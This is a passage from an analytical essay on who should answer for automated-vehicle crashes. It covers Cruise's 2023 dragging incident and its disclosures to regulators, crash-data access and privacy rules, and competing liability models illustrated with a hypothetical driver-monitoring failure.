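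An attentive driver would probably have stayed where they were and looked under the car. Cruise's software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, for which it was designed to pull over and clear the road. The car set off again with the woman underneath and dragged her about 6 metres, reaching 12 km/h, before it stopped on top of her. She survived with severe injuries. The manoeuvre was meant to make the situation safer, but it added to her injuries.

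The car had recorded all of this. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate its response, reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials on 3 October. Cruise intended to play the full video at those meetings and let it "speak for itself". In several of them, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it properly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Cruise also left it out of its statements to the press. The lawyers found poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but no proof that employees had intended to deceive them.

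California's DMV said it had seen only the footage up to the first stop and learnt about the rest from another agency. Cruise insisted it had shown the whole video. Cruise's written reports to NHTSA are harder to excuse, because a bad connection cannot explain why the first two omitted the dragging.

| Date | Authority | Consequence for Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | California DMV | Suspension of its driverless permits |
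| June 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 penalty |
| September 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million penalty and closer supervision |
| November 2024 | US Department of Justice | $500,000 criminal fine for a false report, in an agreement that deferred prosecution |

Cruise's fines came to just over $2.1 million, but the commercial damage was much greater. The company recalled 950 cars to change how they respond to a collision, its chief executive resigned, and it dismissed nine executives and about a quarter of its staff.

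GM built the car, a Chevrolet Bolt, and had controlled Cruise since 2016, but the penalties were imposed on Cruise, which held the permits and filed the reports. After the accident, GM put its own general counsel into Cruise's management. In December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion, GM stopped funding the robotaxis and moved the work into its own driver-assistance programme. An owner can therefore end a subsidiary's business without having to explain to a regulator what it knew about the subsidiary's reports.

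NHTSA's current order would not reliably prevent this from happening again. Companies still describe their own crashes. The free-text description is the only field they must keep up to date that can cover what the car did after the impact, and a company may ask to keep part of it confidential. Several companies used to have to report the same crash, which gave NHTSA a chance to notice discrepancies.

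In May NHTSA rejected independent verification because it would delay reports and increase the burden on companies. It added that it can investigate and does not rely only on what companies tell it. Verification would delay reports if it had to come first, but NHTSA could ask for the raw recording with the report and check it later. It expects about 6,500 five-day reports a year, or 18 a day. Its staff could not watch every video, but companies would be less likely to leave out the last 6 metres if they knew that staff checked some of the videos.

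### Who may see the data?

In Germany, cars with Level 3 or similar functions must store the time and place of each change of control, takeover request and technical fault. The police may demand these data, and the owner must arrange for injured people to get them if needed for a claim. The data must be deleted after six months, or after three years if the car was in an accident.

Under American federal law, the data in a crash recorder belongs to the vehicle's owner or lessee. Others generally need consent or a court order to access it, with exceptions such as federal safety investigations. The law does not cover the much richer logs and videos that manufacturers upload to their own servers. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, lets owners obtain data from connected products, including cars, and have it sent to others, such as insurers. A pedestrian has no such right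 because she is not the car's user, so she depends on a court to order disclosure.

Insurers that have paid a victim also need the data to reclaim the money from whoever was responsible. Suppliers usually have only the access their contracts give them, while the manufacturer has the logs, the software to decode them and the engineers who know what each entry means. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the victims needed a forensic expert to recover data that Tesla said it had not known existed.

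Press reports on China's draft road traffic law did not explain how the police would obtain a car's data, and no later account appears to explain it. Since January 2026, new models in China have had to meet a mandatory standard for storing automated-driving data. The draft puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer, so a company that disputes a violation has a reason to produce the log, unless the log would show that the system was on.

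Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reports that the US transport secretary asked Congress in July 2026 to support national data sharing on automated vehicles.

#### The privacy objection

Cars that can record who was driving can also record where their owners spend the night. Cabin cameras film passengers, and outside cameras film people who never agreed to be filmed. Companies have not always protected this data well. Reuters reported in 2023 that Tesla employees had shared private images from customers' cars among themselves, and in 2024 researchers found that CARIAD had left location data from hundreds of thousands of electric cars exposed online.

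A record of who was in control needs very little personal information. The storage system required by Regulation No. 157 records events and their times, but not video or the route. The EU's additional rules for crash recorders, published on EUR-Lex, require protection against manipulation, a standard interface for retrieving the data and a way to anonymise it. Germany's deletion periods limit how long anyone can use the log to track a driver's habits.

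These measures do less for video, which was decisive in the Cruise case because no list of events would have shown a woman under the car. Authorities could require companies to keep the footage recorded between the moments before a collision and the car's final stop, and let them delete the rest. Some German insurers have suggested having an independent trustee hold accident data, so that neither the carmaker nor the injured person's lawyer decides what the other sees. A trustee would need funding and could be hacked. It would also receive only what the car transmitted, so somebody would still have to check that the manufacturer had not designed the car to leave anything out.

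## How should responsibility be divided between the companies?

Investigators may know from the logs and update records exactly what each company did and still disagree about which company should be held responsible. The three-company Level 3 car from the responsibility matrix shows why.

Suppose the carmaker has sold this car for a year and customers complain about false alarms. The monitoring supplier writes an update that raises its unit from the low threshold, which misses 5 per cent of sleeping drivers, to the high one, which misses 20 per cent. The release notes mention the change in one line. The carmaker, which is responsible for choosing the threshold, sends the update to its cars overnight without testing it on sleeping drivers, and nobody tells the software developer.

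A month later a driver falls asleep on a motorway, and the unit reports that he is available. Twenty minutes later the car reaches roadworks with no hard shoulder. It issues a takeover request, gets no response and stops in a lane of moving traffic, where a van runs into it. The van's driver, Jana, is severely injured. With the old threshold, the car would probably have woken the man or stopped on the hard shoulder several kilometres earlier.

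The five main positions on responsibility lead to different results for this crash:

| Position | Who answers? | Why would the supplier take care? | What must Jana do to get compensation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company answers to the public | The carmaker, to the regulator | Its contract with the carmaker | Claim from the car's insurer, without proving fault |
| Responsibility follows the ability to understand and change the system | The people at the supplier and the carmaker who changed and approved the threshold | It answers for what it knew or could have found out | Rely on other rules, because this position does not cover compensation |
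| The computer driver owes the care of a human driver | The manufacturer, as if it had been driving | Its contract with the manufacturer | Show that a careful driver would not have stopped there |
| Each party answers for its own duties | The carmaker and the supplier, if both neglected a duty, and perhaps the driver | Penalties for neglecting its duties | Find out who neglected what, unless an insurer pays first |
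| The driver answers while he can override | The sleeping man | Hardly any reason | Claim from him or his insurer |

### One company answers to the public

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act grew out of a proposal by the Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission, two public bodies that advise on law reform. They summarised it in *Automated Vehicles* (2022), after three consultations and more than 350 meetings. They reasoned that a person in the driver's seat who need not watch the road cannot be the main person accountable for how the car drives. They also rejected leaving that person partly responsible, because a passive monitor can do little about a sudden problem and the law should not blame him for missing it.

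The commissions instead gave responsibility to the company that puts the car forward for authorisation. This company is the first point of contact if things go wrong, and it must show that it was closely involved in assessing the car's safety, according to a consultation summary from the Scottish Law Commission. A carmaker could therefore not give this role to a subsidiary that knew nothing about the engineering. The company also needs enough money to update its software, pay fines and organise a recall.

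The commissions wanted to treat a car's bad driving as a regulatory matter so that the regulator and the company could focus on understanding what happened and preventing it from happening again. Injured people do not have to wait for the outcome. Jana's claim would go to the car's insurer while the carmaker and the supplier were still disputing the release notes.

The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles* (2019) reports that most respondents to the first consultation supported making one company answerable. Only three disagreed, one of whom doubted that a company could accept full responsibility unless it also controlled how the system was installed and maintained. Uber neither agreed nor disagreed. It pointed out that a ride-hailing platform that influences a car's route, or a manufacturer that fits another company's driving system to a finished vehicle, might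 not be the right party to vouch for that system. The commissions answered that the companies could decide among themselves which of them would come forward to vouch for the system, and promised to clarify the duties of fleet operators later.

Making one company answerable may lead its suppliers to take less care. Suppose the contract caps the supplier's liability at €1 million. Testing the new threshold on sleeping drivers would cost €2 million and prevent crashes that would cost €6 million over two years, but the supplier would save at most €1 million by paying for the test. The carmaker, which bears the rest of the loss, would pay for it, but only if someone there had noticed the line in the release notes. Six other carmakers also buy the unit, so a regulator might deal with seven companies separately about the same fault.

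Supporters can reply that the carmaker has every reason to audit its suppliers, refuse such caps and buy elsewhere if a supplier is careless. A regulator that collects data on all authorised cars could also notice that seven models have the same problem. This reply works well for a large carmaker with several suppliers to choose from, but is weaker for a small one that depends on a powerful developer.

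### Responsibility follows understanding

Researchers on meaningful human control would look for the people who could understand and change what the car did. Calvert and colleagues argue that people should bear responsibility only if they have control and some knowledge of the system. A software update is a form of distal control, so the supplier's engineers controlled the sleeping man's car when they raised the threshold, and so did whoever at the carmaker approved the release.

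In 2021, Tesla and Mercedes-Benz both had cars that could show entertainment on a screen while moving. Tesla had changed its software at the end of 2020 so that games on the central screen worked while the car was moving. The company said that only passengers should play, but nothing stopped the driver from playing. NHTSA opened an investigation, and within a week Tesla locked the games in moving cars. Mercedes-Benz found that some of its cars could show television and internet content while moving, reported this to NHTSA itself and recalled them. Both companies could remove the distraction, but Tesla did so only under pressure.

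Calvert and colleagues urge manufacturers to make meaningful human control an explicit design aim, with an enforceable plan for achieving it. They also recommend building in a margin for differences between what the software does and what people want, such as extra time for a takeover or a request that the driver confirm something. Buyers could take a short course and a mock exam. In one experiment they cite, drivers who had only read the manual took almost ten times as long to give driving their full attention as drivers with special training.

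Calvert and colleagues want software developers to check that human purposes carry through from one part of the system to the next. They ask regulators to make such checks compulsory, for road infrastructure as well as for vehicles. Developers often train a part towards a narrow goal, such as detecting objects accurately, and the parts together may still fail to do what people want. For example, the monitoring unit's supplier could regard fewer false alarms as an improvement, even though the unit is meant to find out whether someone can take over.

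Sharing responsibility could leave nobody in charge. The supplier understood its new threshold but not what the car would do at roadworks, while the carmaker understood the car but had overlooked the threshold. Each could use what it didn't know as an excuse. A company might even choose not to run a test, because knowing less would make it seem less responsible.

The tracing condition partly answers this question. The supplier could have understood the effect of its threshold, so it could not escape responsibility by avoiding a test. If no single person meets the condition, an authority has, in principle, a reason to refuse approval, although none can reliably detect such a gap.

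### The computer as a driver

William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, are mainly concerned about people in Jana's situation. In *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023), they propose that legislatures create the legal category of a "computer driver" and hold the manufacturer responsible for any driving that would be negligent if a human did it. This is the "reasonable computer driver" standard from the American debate, and it means the injured person does not have to find the fault in the software.

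The proposal also prevents a manufacturer from using good safety statistics to defend a particular crash. A motorist who has driven for 20 years without an accident still has to pay if she runs a red light and hits someone. By the same reasoning, a manufacturer is still responsible for crashes caused by its fleet's bad driving, even if the fleet crashes less often than human drivers.

A court would compare the car's driving with a careful person's. It would not need to examine the monitoring unit, which has no counterpart in ordinary driving because a careful motorist does not have to check whether someone else is asleep. A careful person who knew that he could not drive through roadworks would have stopped before reaching them, so Jana would probably win without anyone mentioning the threshold. To recover money from the supplier, the manufacturer would then have to trace the fault itself.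 With three companies involved, the law would first have to specify which of them counts as the manufacturer.

Engineers may find the standard too vague to design for. The guidelines on Level 4 vehicles from IATSS, a Japanese association for research on traffic and safety, warn that what a "competent and careful driver" would do depends on the situation and becomes clear only in a detailed review of the accident. But the same is true for human drivers, and courts have judged them by such a standard for about a century. People learn to drive under that standard even though the law doesn't list every situation.

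A more serious difficulty is that a manufacturer might leave out useful safety functions for fear of being held responsible for the crashes they cause. Suppose that drivers who fall asleep in conventional cars cause 100 crashes a year. A function that stops the car when the driver does not respond would prevent 90 of them but cause five new ones by stopping in bad places. There would be 85 fewer crashes, but the manufacturer, which was not held responsible for any of the original 100, could face claims for the five new ones. It might reasonably decide to wait until the function was perfect, and more people would die in the meantime.

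Under Widen and Koopman's proposal, the manufacturer would be liable only for stops that a careful driver would have avoided, rather than for every crash to which the function contributed. Manufacturers would then have less reason to leave the function out, though still some. Governments can also make a function compulsory, as UN rules already do for the automatic stop in Level 3 lane-keeping cars, which prevents manufacturers from avoiding claims by leaving it out.

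### Each party answers for its own duties

At a seminar in South Korea's National Assembly on 10 August 2026, Kim Jong-gap, a non-executive director of the Korea Road Traffic Authority, proposed that crash investigators should establish who had which role, authority and duty, and whether each party had fulfilled its duty, instead of who was driving. His remarks appear in a Korean news report, *자율주행차 사고 나면 누구 책임?* ("Who is responsible when a self-driving car crashes?") (설, 2026).

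Kim would examine the responsibility of the transport operator, the manufacturer, the provider of the driving system, the safety manager, remote assistants and maintenance companies, as well as the driver. In his view, the manufacturer should explain what the system can and cannot do and correct defects quickly. The safety manager should check the vehicle's condition, and the maintenance company should maintain the sensors. Kim also opposed basing criminal responsibility on the outcome of a crash alone. Because the Korean rules are spread across several statutes, he called for one law to cover national planning, permits, safety management, accident investigation and penalties.

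This approach is fair to the developer in Jana's case, which would not be held responsible because it had no authority over the threshold and nobody had told it about the change. The supplier could change the threshold in its software but could not send the update to cars. The carmaker had authority over both steps and would probably bear most of the responsibility.

The guidelines from IATSS divide responsibility in a similar way. Whoever writes the algorithm, builds the vehicle, sells it or operates it, including from a distance, must assess the foreseeable risks in their own field and bear the cost of avoiding them. To decide whether someone was negligent, the guidelines use the Hand formula, which takes its name from the American judge Learned Hand. A party is negligent if it omits a precaution and

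*C* < *P* × *L*

where *C* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of an accident without it, and *L* the loss the accident would cause.

In the earlier example of 100,000 cars, the high threshold misses 750 more sleeping drivers a year than the low one. Suppose one in a thousand of these cases leads to a crash that costs €4 million. The expected loss is

750 × 0.001 × €4 million = €3 million a year

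or €6 million over two years. The test would have cost €2 million, so the carmaker was negligent to omit it. If the cars had been fewer or the crashes milder, the same omission might have been acceptable.

The guidelines also describe the standard as making "every possible effort", which is stricter than the formula. A company making every possible effort would pay €10 million to prevent €6 million of harm, but under the formula it would not have to. IATSS does not reconcile the two, and a supplier deciding how much to spend on testing would need to know which one applies. The guidelines are clearer about inexperience. A company that is much worse at assessing risks than is normal in its industry counts as negligent.

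Dividing duties this precisely can leave a gap between them. The supplier may have had a duty to report the change, and it did so in the release notes. The carmaker may have had a duty to run its standard tests, and it ran them, but none involved a sleeping driver. If neither company breached a duty, Jana has nobody to sue. IATSS avoids this result for victims by requiring compensation whether or not anyone committed a crime. Preventing the next crash is harder. A legislature could give one company the duty to check that the others' duties leave no gaps, but that would mean adopting much of the Law Commissions' scheme.

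### The driver who could have taken over

Manufacturers of supervised systems argue that the driver remains responsible as long as he can override the car, and that he might watch the road less if they were held responsible for his lapses. Tesla tells drivers, in a notice that Calvert and colleagues quote, that its Autopilot features "require active driver supervision and do not make the vehicle autonomous".

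The manufacturers make this argument about Level 2 cars, and some lawmakers and engineers apply a limited version of it at Level 3. The SAE's definitions suggest that the person in the seat should react to evident failures such as a burst tyre, even without a takeover request. Under German law, people in the seat are expected to react to obvious circumstances, and under French law to emergency vehicles. About half of the respondents to the 2019 consultation by the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission did not want the rules against distracted driving relaxed for Level 3 cars. Two of the three who opposed making a single company answerable thought the person in the seat should be liable instead.

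The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission considered this too much to ask of someone whom the law allows to look away. Even attentive drivers often lose control when a tyre bursts, and a person who is hard of hearing or listening to loud music may not notice a siren. The commissions thought the person in the driving seat should only have to respond to a clear takeover request that gives them enough time. They also recommended that this person should not be allowed to sleep. The man in Jana's case could therefore be held responsible for sleeping, and the carmaker could still be held responsible for a car that failed to detect that he was asleep.

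A driver who can turn the wheel is also not necessarily in control. *Full platoon control in Truck Platooning* (Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues, 2018) discusses lorries that automatically follow a leading lorry at very short distances. In its hypothetical example, the leader, John, skips the exit for Rotterdam without telling anyone. Some of the drivers behind him steer off at the exit, while the others follow him and arrive late. Their boss dismisses everyone who followed, on the grounds that they only had to steer.

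The researchers think the boss is wrong, because the designers made the lorries respond to John's plans and not to those of the drivers behind him. The problem is worse in an emergency, because the lorries may be only 0.3 seconds apart, or less than 7 metres at 80 km/h, so the drivers behind can hardly see the road and cannot react in time. Calvert and colleagues conclude that a driver who is physically unable to control his lorry in a critical situation should not be responsible for its movements while it follows the leader. They advise designers to let each lorry take account of its own driver's destination and to keep the leader informed about the other vehicles and their drivers.

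A manufacturer can fairly answer that the drivers chose to join the platoon, and that the man on the motorway chose to close his eyes, or at least to drive when he was tired. That justifies holding him partly responsible, but not ignoring the companies that promised him a car that would notice. Blaming only the driver would also give the supplier an incentive to build a unit that could prove afterwards that he had been asleep rather than one that woke him, because the first would be worth more to its customers.

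### Which of these disagreements could evidence settle?

Several of the arguments depend on facts that researchers could investigate. To find out whether holding a single company responsible makes suppliers careless, they could compare defects in parts sold with and without a contractual cap on the supplier's liability. The contracts are confidential, but a regulator or a group of insurers could obtain them. The European Union's new liability law, which makes software developers directly liable, offers another comparison. Its results would be hard to interpret because the software will be changing at the same time.

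Researchers could also look for safety functions that carmakers introduced later in countries with stricter duties than in other countries. They could compare monitoring data from before and after a change in the law to find out whether liability keeps drivers attentive. The length of the takeover period is also still partly unsettled, since the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission noted only that reviews suggested 10 seconds might be adequate.

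Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same data. Respondents told the commissions that automated cars should be safer than human drivers, but their figures ranged from 5 to 75 per cent safer. Some argued that even a small improvement would save lives immediately and let the technology develop. Others said the public would never accept a machine that drove like a bad human driver, however well it drove on average. The commissions called the choice of safety level essentially a political question and left it to ministers. Nobody who took part argued that the benefits of automated cars would justify more injuries.

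People also disagree about whose safety matters most. IATSS imagines two companies whose cars are involved in 94 deaths each. Company A's cars kill 10 of their occupants and 84 other people, while Company B's kill one occupant and 93 others. Many buyers would choose Company B, so a company that answers mainly to its customers would have a reason to build cars like Company B's. IATSS thinks that people outside the car should have at least the same priority as its occupants, because the car creates the danger, but it accepts that others disagree and wants a national debate.

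Views on punishment depend on both facts and values. One respondent to the 2019 British consultation insisted that individuals, not large limited companies, should be liable. Some people want to prosecute the engineer who raised the threshold because they expect it to make other engineers careful. They might change their minds if a study showed that the threat of prosecution made engineers hide their mistakes. People who want to prosecute her because they think she deserves it would have no reason to reconsider.
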